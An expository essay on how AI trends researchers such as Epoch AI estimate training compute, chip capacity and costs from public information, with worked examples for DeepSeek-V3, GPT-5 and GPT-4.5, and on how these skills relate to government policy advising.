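# The analytical skills of AI trends researchers and their use in policy advising

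## What AI trends researchers do and what policy advisers are asked for

AI trends researchers use data to measure and project what goes into artificial intelligence systems (computing power, chips, electricity, money) and what the finished systems can do. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both employ such researchers. AI companies publish only part of the data these researchers need, so much of the work is estimating from incomplete public information. Policy advisers help public decision-makers, such as ministers, legislators and agency heads, choose among options. They may work inside or outside government.

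The two jobs have started to overlap. Governments have written rules that depend on quantities which trends researchers estimate, and some trends researchers now answer officials' questions for a fee.

### How Epoch AI began and what it produces

In 2020 Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish mathematician and computer engineer, began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen. As he told Henshall for *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (2024), he found that nobody was systematically analysing how machine learning had changed over the preceding years. He and a friend, Pablo Villalobos, went through hundreds of academic papers in their spare time and recorded how much computing power and data had gone into each significant model. Sevilla then paused the doctorate and called for volunteers, who formed a group in 2021, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. The group published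 its first large analysis early in 2022 and founded Epoch AI that April. By the end of 2025 the institute had 21 full-time staff (Epoch AI, 2026).

The database came first, and everything else still depends on it. It holds 3,731 models, the oldest from 1950. For each one, the staff try to record the developer, the date, the size of the model, the hardware and the computing power used in training, with notes on the evidence. They often can't, and only 1,429 entries, or 38%, have a figure for training compute, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Epoch AI also labels an entry "Confident" if its figures should be right to within a factor of three, "Likely" for a factor of ten and "Speculative" for a factor of thirty.

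Researchers fill some of the gaps with estimates. In September 2026, Isabel Juniewicz estimated the value of chips reaching China despite American export controls by comparing Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, describes the difference as "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The wording is careful because a mismatch between two countries' customs records can have other causes.

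With enough estimates, a researcher can fit a trend line. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled data on 123 milestone systems and found that the computing power used for training had doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and roughly every six months afterwards. Researchers can extend such lines to make a forecast. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch's researchers extended the trends in compute, power and data to 2030. They looked for bottlenecks that might disrupt these trends, judged each one surmountable, and projected what AI might then do in four fields, including software engineering and weather prediction.

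The people who build a forecasting model may not fully believe its forecasts. An earlier Epoch model gave a 50% chance that by 2033 there would be AI able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, but Sevilla told Henshall that his colleagues' personal predictions ranged from a decade to a century away.

Most of what AI trends researchers publish is short. In 2025, Epoch AI published 38 brief data analyses and 40 newsletter issues, compared with 14 reports and papers. It favored short formats because its readers are busy and the industry moves fast.

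### Units, scales and growth rates

Trends researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of floating point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the rate that measures a chip's speed.

Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, an 8 with 23 zeros after it. Epoch AI cites Meta's figure of 1.72 million chip-hours for the run, so a single chip would have needed about 196 years. As of September 2026, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had an estimate was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 600 times as much as Llama 2 70B.

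An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The number of orders of magnitude between two quantities is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio, so Grok 4 is about 2.8 orders of magnitude above Llama 2 70B. The smallest and largest systems in the 2022 paper are about 19 orders of magnitude apart. Grades as loose as "within a factor of three" can still be useful because an error of that size is about half an order of magnitude, which hardly moves a point on a chart with that range.

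The same error can matter a great deal for a legal purpose. If an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is accurate to within a factor of three, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.7 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵. If a law imposes duties at a threshold of 10²⁵, nobody can tell from the estimate alone whether the law covers the model.

Charts of training compute almost always need a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the value by a fixed amount instead of adding a fixed amount. If a chart with an ordinary linear scale were one metre tall with Grok 4 at the top, Llama 2 70B would sit less than two millimetres above the bottom, and every model from before 2010 would be indistinguishable from zero. On a logarithmic scale, anything that grows by a constant factor each year follows a straight line, whose slope is the growth in orders of magnitude per year.

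People quote such growth in three ways: as a yearly factor, as orders of magnitude per year, or as a doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. Converting between them takes one equation. If something grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g to the power T over T years. The doubling time is the T for which this equals 2:

T = log 2 / log g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, puts the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at 2.5 times a year. The doubling time is the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) divided by that of 2.5 (0.398), which is 0.756 years, or about nine months. As a check, growth over three quarters of a year is 2.5 to the power 0.75, or 1.99 times. The logarithm of 2.5 is also the growth in orders of magnitude per year.

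| Quantity | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 9 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 1.7 years |

These figures are easy to misread. Growth of 2.5 times is an increase of 150%, not 250%. The first row shows new chips per quarter, not the total installed, which readers could easily miss in a headline about capacity "doubling every nine months". The rate also applies only to its period. For 2023, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give roughly 6 times a year, or a doubling in under five months.

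It is also safer to convert a growth rate to a doubling time before rounding it. Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.4 orders of magnitude per year for the largest models and a doubling time of 9.9 months, but converting the rounded 0.4 gives 9.0 months.

Modest differences in doubling time also compound into large differences in compute, so an official's plans can depend heavily on which estimate they use. OpenAI researchers reported a doubling time of 3.4 months in 2018, whereas the 2022 paper gives 5.7 months for ordinary-sized models since 2010. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 200,000 and the second by about 1,500.

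### What a policy adviser produces

Policy advisers produce work that someone else has to act on, such as a briefing before a meeting, a memo comparing options, draft text for a law or guideline, or a recommendation due on a date the adviser did not choose.

The memo is the best documented of these, because universities teach it. Their guides show what instructors recommend, but are only indirect evidence of what officials use. POMED (2014), a Washington organisation concerned with democracy in the Middle East, says a memo usually introduces a timely problem, presents possible solutions, evaluates them, recommends one or more, and argues for the choice. Its guide treats new knowledge as worth producing only insofar as it informs what political actors do, whereas for an academic, or for Epoch AI, a better estimate of training compute is worth publishing for its own sake.

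Harvard Kennedy School teaches students to write policy memos using a case in which the reader is a superintendent with overcrowded schools. Before writing, students ask what she already knows, whether she wants to solve the problem, why she hasn't done so, what political and legal constraints she faces, and whether the problem is hers to solve. They use the answers to decide what to include in the memo. They then make a table of the practical options and the criteria for judging them.

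Teachers disagree about parts of a memo's form. Boston University's *Policy Memos* recommends an "inverted pyramid", which, unlike an academic paper, starts with the essential information and continues in descending order of importance. Slides from Harvard Kennedy School (2022) give the first half of the memo to the problem and its data, and the second half to options and the solution. They also say that a memo must advise, and that the writer should set out trade-offs, a first choice, fallback positions and the steps for carrying the choice out. MIT Communication Lab, writing for scientists, allows a memo to recommend, to lay out several options with their pros and cons, or simply to summarise the relevant information, so long as it fits on a single page that a policymaker can use to decide.

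That last kind of memo is close to what trends researchers already write. The others go beyond it, as the example of a compute threshold shows. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model's developer. The European Union's AI Act has one, as did President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked. If an official had to decide whether to change such a threshold, a trends researcher would estimate how many models will cross it in each coming year, give ranges, and describe the method. An adviser would compare keeping the threshold, raising it, and replacing it with some other test. The adviser would judge each option by how many developers it covers, which dangerous models it misses, how many staff the regulator has, and whether the official has the legal power to make the change. The researcher's estimates would help with only one of these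 criteria, perhaps two.

Epoch AI deliberately makes no official policy recommendations. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla writes that the institute is not a policy think tank. Its staff might estimate how many developers a threshold would affect, and might point out that keeping the scope narrow will require raising the threshold. They tell the government what it would have to do to achieve a given goal, but leave it to others to say whether the government should pursue that goal.

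### Where the two jobs meet

Even so, Epoch AI has been working for governments for some years. Its list of donors and clients, *Funders*, includes consultations for the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024 and 2025 and, in 2026, for the EU AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its staff also briefed members of the US Congress and British officials in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Work with our experts*, some clients pay a retainer and get answers within 24 hours. Others book a one-hour call, for which Epoch AI suggests questions such as whether a claim about a model's training compute is sound.

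In October 2025 Epoch AI advertised a full-time post, *Researcher, Consultations*, that combined trends research with advising. The salary was around $100,000. The new researcher would answer questions from governments, investors and AI companies on Slack within a day. Within a few days of a major model release, they would send clients a brief on whether the model was above or below trend. They would also write longer reports and hold private calls.

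The duties are those of a trends researcher working to short deadlines. Epoch AI wanted estimates and forecasts "based on limited information" for quantities such as computing resources and future capabilities. It also wanted checks on technical claims, such as a laboratory's report of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad or the reported training cost of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Written analysis had to turn technical detail into "actionable takeaways", with transparent reasoning and quantified uncertainty. The institute sought someone who learns new subjects quickly and has done research in at least one part of the AI supply chain, from hardware to AI research itself. Forecasting experience was a bonus, and the institute encouraged people who did not meet every criterion to apply.

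The advertisement asks for clear writing but leaves out much of what a government adviser does. Epoch AI did not ask for experience in drafting law or building coalitions, or for knowledge of how a ministry or legislature works. It makes no policy recommendations, and several of its clients are investment firms, so it has little use for these skills. The advertisement is therefore poor evidence of what an adviser inside government needs, though it is good evidence of which analytical skills a government will pay outsiders for.

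The post may have been short-lived as a separate job. Epoch AI opened it on October 8, 2025 and closed applications on October 24. Copies remain on job boards, one with an extra line asking for strong coding skills, but the institute's careers page, *Join us in understanding the path of AI*, no longer listed it in late November 2026. A later advertisement from the same team, *(Senior) Researcher*, includes consulting as one part of a broader research job. Its requests for estimation, forecasting and checking claims are almost identically worded.

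The question is which of a trends researcher's skills transfer to advising a government, and what the researcher would still have to learn. Here, a skill transfers if it keeps its value in the new job. Converting a yearly growth rate into a doubling time surely transfers, since the arithmetic is the same in a ministry. Epoch's habit of withholding a recommendation is less certain to transfer, because it protects the institute's neutrality but would fail the Harvard instructors' first requirement of a memo. Direct studies of trends researchers who advise governments are scarce, so for most skills the evidence comes from research on officials in other fields and from the accounts of employers and practitioners.

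## Estimating training compute from public information

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, a researcher only has to copy the figure and check its units. More often, the researcher has to estimate it from other information. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, describes three methods. A researcher can count operations using the size of the model and its training data, calculate the compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, or infer it from the finished model's test scores. The choice depends mostly on what the developer has disclosed.

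### Counting operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text cut into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For such a model, training compute is approximately

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. If the developer goes through the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

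The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. In some papers, the multiplication and addition count as one operation, so copying their totals without adjustment gives an estimate that is off by a factor of two. A backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this requires two calculations for each layer of the network, one for how the error depends on the layer's parameters and one for how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter, and the total is 6. Changing the parameters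 adds little, because developers usually do it once for a large batch of tokens.

The formula is approximate because it counts some parameters that aren't used in arithmetic and leaves out operations that don't involve parameters. Epoch AI's worked example is the original Transformer of 2017, the design that today's language models are based on. It has about 213 million parameters, and its developers trained it on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ by adding up the operations layer by layer. Most of the difference comes from 62 million parameters in tables whose values the model looks up instead of multiplying. Without them, the formula gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸.

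The formula can also underestimate compute because it leaves out the extra compute that attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, needs for longer texts. This error is usually small. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵.

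Using the wrong N can cause a much larger error. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, but sends each token to only a few of them, so only the parameters active for each token belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. A researcher who used the larger number would overestimate its training compute 18-fold.

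### Multiplying chips by time

If the developer has described its hardware instead, the formula is

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

The chip's datasheet lists its peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the training run achieves, typically 30 to 50% for large runs according to Epoch AI.

Its example is ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for a day or of one chip for 2,500 days. A V100 can do 125 × 10¹² operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With utilisation at 30%:

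2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Of the inputs to this estimate, only the number of chip-days came from OpenAI. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization, and it assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company was training the model in 2020. At 50% utilization, the estimate would be 13.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Chips fall short of their peak speed because they sit idle while waiting for data from memory, results from other chips, or an earlier step to finish. Epoch AI cites figures of 25% of peak for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, while Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60% for language models. A wrong guess within that range could put the compute estimate off by up to a factor of three.

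The number format matters as much. A chip can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits typically doubles the number of operations it can do per second. Each chip therefore has several peak speeds, and the researcher has to choose one. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reported one week of training on a single V100 chip but not the number format or whether the chip's specialised circuits were used. Epoch AI estimates that these omissions could change the compute figure by a factor of four. Datasheets can also mislead, because Nvidia lists a higher speed for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, and ordinary training does not reach it.

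Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information for both methods, because it rarely knows the chips' utilisation. The hardware method covers everything the chips did, however unusual the training, but it can't separate one activity from another on the same chips.

### Both methods on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains nearly all the information that both methods need. During pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took 2.664 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market.

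Counting operations gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Before using the chip-hours, a researcher would check that they fit the other figures. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.664 million, which matches the reported figure. Across the cluster's 2,048 chips, that is about 54 days, consistent with DeepSeek's statement that pretraining took less than two months. The same document also gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, but that includes later phases of training, so a researcher shouldn't combine it with a token count for pretraining alone.

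The next step needs a peak speed. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy arithmetic and more precise ones for the rest. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* puts the H800's 16-bit peak at 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. For 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* uses 1.5 × 10¹⁵, on the assumption that DeepSeek had the slower, plug-in-card version of the chip. Doubling the 16-bit figure gives about 2.0 × 10¹⁵ for the faster version. The 2.664 million hours are 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, which gives:

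| Assumed number format and peak speed | Estimate at 30% utilisation | Estimate at 50% utilisation | Utilisation needed to match 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 0.99 × 10¹⁵ per second | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| 8-bit, slower version, 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 23% |
| 8-bit, faster version, 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 17% |

DeepSeek did the same number of operations whichever row is right. The rows differ only because the researcher has to multiply by a speed that DeepSeek didn't state. Someone who wrongly assumed 16-bit arithmetic and then guessed a utilisation of 35% would get the same answer as the operation count, because the two errors cancel out.

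Epoch AI took the middle row and calculated a utilisation of 23%. Using this figure in the hardware formula to confirm the operation count would be circular, because the figure was derived from that count. It can still be checked for plausibility. It is low for a large run, which Epoch AI attributes to DeepSeek spreading the experts over many chips, so that tokens had to travel constantly between them. By a rough and deliberately pessimistic calculation, one part of this traffic would have taken 11 days if DeepSeek had done nothing to reduce or hide it. Many people suspected at the time that DeepSeek had understated its chip-hours, and hence its costs. Epoch AI found no evidence of that, and thought the reported figures were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

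Other estimates are similar. *How DeepSeek Did It* gives 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from multiplying the active parameters by six, which would bring the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training compute, which predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours.

DeepSeek-V3 is a single, unusually well-documented model. Erben and colleagues report a comparison of the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A linear fit to one set of estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.897).

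The factor of 1.4 is more useful than the R². A high R² is easy to get when models range from small to enormous, because even a twofold error barely changes their ranking. The study suggests taking the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product), which would be within a factor of about 1.18 of each when they differ by a factor of 1.4. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't show that the mean is closer to the truth. Agreement between the methods also wouldn't reveal that a developer had misreported its tokens and chip-hours consistently. And because the developers of all 23 models disclosed the inputs, the comparison can't show how well either method works when the inputs are guesses.

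### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, researchers can still use the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, as some evidence of its training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher.

Epoch AI used this method in compiling a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It collected the scores of models whose compute it knew and, for each benchmark, fitted an S-shaped curve to score against compute. The curve has that shape because scores level off at the bottom and the top. A simple version is

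S = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where S is the score as a fraction, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score half marks, and k is the steepness. To estimate the compute of a closed model, the researcher solves for x:

x = m + ln(S / (1 − S)) / k

Each benchmark gives its own estimate, and Epoch AI took the median.

The equation shows why an easy benchmark is of little use for estimating compute. If k is 2, raising a score from 50% to 53% increases the estimate by about 15%, whereas raising it from 95% to 98% triples the estimate. Near the top of the curve, a few lucky answers could therefore make a training run look far larger than it was.

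To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, one model or one model family at a time, and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The benchmark-based estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the true figure was 0.79 × 10²⁵. That error wrongly places the model above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

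The test also used the models that the method suits best. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute used to train newer ones. Epoch AI tried to limit this by fitting only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Even so, it declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores, because the model came out later than the others. It also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores depend partly on computation after training, so the curve would overestimate their training compute.

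Models trained with more compute also do not always score much higher. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores can't serve as data on how scores depend on compute. Suppose a researcher uses a curve of scores against compute to estimate the compute of twenty closed models, then adds those models to the chart. The new points will lie on or near the curve because the researcher used it to place them. The relationship will look tighter and better supported, although the new points provide no evidence for it. Epoch AI therefore tells users to leave these values out of such analyses, and records the method behind each estimate so that users can identify them.

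### GPT-5, a closed model

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without publishing its parameter count, its number of training tokens, or the chips and time used to train it. Researchers therefore cannot calculate its training compute directly by either of the main methods. Its benchmark scores are also a poor guide to its training compute, because GPT-5 is a reasoning model.

Epoch AI made an estimate anyway, by guessing at the parts. A model like GPT-5 first goes through pretraining and then through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. If r is the compute for reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining compute, then

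C = 6 × N × D × (1 + r)

Epoch AI guessed the values of N and D, and guessed that r lay between 10% and 200%. Its median estimate for the total was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

These guesses leave much uncertain. A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens would need 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, but so would one with twice the parameters and half the tokens. If reinforcement learning used 10% as much compute as pretraining, the total for either model would be 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it used 200% as much, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.7 times higher.

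The range for r had to be wide because training methods were changing fast. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that until recently most language models received about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in all later training, which would make r about 1%. New methods for training reasoning models arrived around September 2024, and by one estimate developers could increase the later compute tenfold every four months. Eight months at that pace would take r from 1% to 100%.

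Extrapolating from earlier models would have given a much worse answer. OpenAI had increased training compute roughly 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so another 100-fold increase would put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 40 times the estimate Epoch AI reached by considering the parts.

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It was less confident in its median estimate for GPT-5, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Benchmark scores alone hardly support the comparison, since they give an estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, too close to the GPT-5 figure to separate the two. Hardware estimates support it better. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* assumes that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, a range based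 partly on satellite images, for 90 to 165 days. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at 30% utilisation, the total is between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the bottom of that range is well above the median for GPT-5, although GPT-5 could still reach it if its reinforcement learning used twice as much compute as its pretraining.

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run, which produced the released model. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A headline saying that OpenAI had used less computing power would have misled most readers.

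### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and secrecy

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to count operations, because the model produces much of its own training material. The number of tokens depends on how many problems the model attempts, how many answers it gives to each and how long they are. Epoch AI based its estimate for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which started from DeepSeek-V3, on 8,000 training steps, 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, or about 2 trillion tokens. It allowed 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, rather than the usual 6, because V3's form of attention takes a lot of compute when the model generates text. This gave about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of the compute used for V3's pretraining.

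Epoch AI took the steps and the answer length from DeepSeek's paper on R1, and the numbers of questions and answers from an earlier DeepSeek project. It named those numbers as its largest source of uncertainty. It estimated that the chip time for R1's extra training cost about $1 million, and thought this figure was equally likely to be too high or too low. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech's massive AI spending*. The estimate was therefore too high by a factor of about three, even though DeepSeek had published an unusual amount of information.

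In extreme cases, the 6ND formula misses nearly all of the compute because it counts only the training passes. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself and searching through many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took 10¹¹, so the training passes made up less than 1% of the compute.

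The hardware method works better for reinforcement learning, since the chips are in use either way, but it needs a different utilisation rate. Generating answers one token at a time uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35% for pretraining. A researcher who applied 30% to all the chip-hours would overestimate the total compute, and could correct the error only by knowing how the developer divided those hours between the two.

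Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, complicates both the definition and the measurement of training compute. If a large model writes the text that trains a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to write that text, or even to train the large model. Erben and colleagues would generally leave out data that could train any number of other models, but they note that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Under any definition, the 6ND formula covers only the small model's own training, and its developer's chip records may not cover the writing if another company's model did it. The synthetic data may still improve the small model's benchmark scores, in which case the benchmark method would count compute used elsewhere as part of the small model's training run.

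Secrecy affects some methods more than others. Developers often treat a model's design and dataset size as trade secrets, so the information needed to count operations tends to become unavailable first. Large clusters are harder to hide because they need buildings, electricity and financing. Benchmark scores remain public, but Epoch AI won't use them to estimate compute for reasoning models, which now include many leading models. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP included OpenAI's o1 and o3 without compute estimates. Epoch AI judged only that OpenAI had probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and that the company had enough hardware for training on that scale.

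For the closed models of 2026, Epoch AI relies more on measures that don't require knowing a training run's compute. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* lists these models by their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. This score measures the model's capabilities and doesn't give its training compute in FLOP. Grok 4, from July 2025, still has the highest training compute of the models Epoch AI has estimated, although developers may well have done larger runs since.

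Epoch AI also estimates the computing capacity of whole companies. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) draws on disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and analysis of data centres. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Such a figure can set a ceiling on the size of a training run. If OpenAI had used all of those chips for a single run of 100 days, at 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 30% utilisation, the run would have reached 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about nine times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Any actual run would be much smaller, since about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users and much of the rest probably went to experiments. The ceiling could still help an official judge whether a run of 10²⁸ FLOP was plausible by early 2026.

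### Habits the work trains

Researchers who estimate training compute have to trace numbers to their source. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on comments from Anthropic that suggested a training cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". From that cost, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. One such comment appears in a note that the programmer Willison (2025) posted on his blog. The note's writer had published an article on the model, after which Anthropic told the writer that it had cost that much and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. It's reasonable to base an estimate on a vague sum of money and an upper limit, but a reader who saw only the 3.4 × 10²⁵ would think the figure was much firmer.

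When two formulas should give the same answer, researchers can use one to check the other. The check is most useful when the two methods share few inputs, as with the token count and the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3. A crude second method can also help. Inflection AI said that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 10²⁵ FLOP for the previous version, Inflection-2, and Inflection-2.5 did better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI concluded that Inflection-2.5 had probably used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, and recorded its compute as 10²⁵ FLOP.

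That choice put the model on the list of those trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and a different analyst might have left it off. Because Epoch AI recorded its assumptions, anyone can see that the entry depends on a guess about GPT-4's compute and a judgement about progress between two versions. If OpenAI ever published GPT-4's training compute, a researcher could quickly correct the figure. Without the notes, they would have to redo the estimate, or more likely would keep citing the old one.

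## Estimating costs and other unreported quantities

Developers seldom publish what a model cost to build, how much electricity it uses or how many copies of it their chips could run. Researchers estimate such quantities by splitting them into parts that are easier to guess. The result is called a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for such quick calculations. Linnemann and Azhar use the term only when the guesses are multiplied together, but researchers also add parts, as in a company's accounts. A calculation that uses the training compute formulas in the previous section is also a Fermi estimate if the researcher has to guess one of the inputs.

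### The procedure, worked for GPT-4.5

A researcher starts by defining the quantity. The cost of GPT-4.5, for example, could mean the cost of the final training run, the research behind it, or the data centre. In an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI used the cost of renting the chips for the final training run. It then split that cost into three parts and gave each a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value.

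| Part | Low | High | Middle | Middle to either end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 | factor of 1.58 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | 122 | factor of 1.35 |
| Rental price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 | factor of 1.41 |

The middle values are geometric means. Multiplying them together, with 24 hours to the day, gives about $390 million.

The last step is to compare the result with a figure that doesn't depend on the same inputs. Press reports imply that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, so a $390 million run is possible. This check is weak, but it would catch some errors, such as multiplying by 24 twice, which would give $9.4 billion.

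### How errors combine

The estimate also needs a range. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million and multiplying the three high values gives $1.2 billion. That range is too wide, because the three guesses are unlikely to all be too low or all be too high.

On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so the errors of the parts add up. If they are independent, some will be positive and some negative, and they will partly cancel. When each part is uncertain by a factor f, and the errors are roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, the factor F for the product is

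log F = √((log f₁)² + (log f₂)² + (log f₃)²)

For GPT-4.5, the three logarithms are 0.199, 0.132 and 0.151, so log F = 0.28 and F = 1.9. The cost is then between about $200 million and $750 million, again with 80% probability.

Because the formula squares each term, the widest range affects F the most. Learning the exact number of chips would reduce F from 1.9 to 1.6, while learning the exact number of days would reduce it only to 1.8. A researcher with limited time should therefore try to narrow the range for the number of chips first.

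When several estimates share an error, it does not cancel out in their total. Suppose a researcher estimates that each of ten training runs cost $10 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $20 million. If the ten errors are independent, the 90% interval for the total is about $86 million to $136 million. If the errors all come from one uncertain rental price, the ten estimates are all too high or all too low, and the interval is $50 million to $200 million.

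Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used Monte Carlo simulation to handle uncertain inputs. They drew random values for these inputs 50,000 times, calculated the total each time, and took their range from the spread of the results. Within each draw, they used the same rental price and utilisation assumptions for every model because they thought these depended mostly on market conditions. Separate draws for each model would have made the total look more certain than it was.

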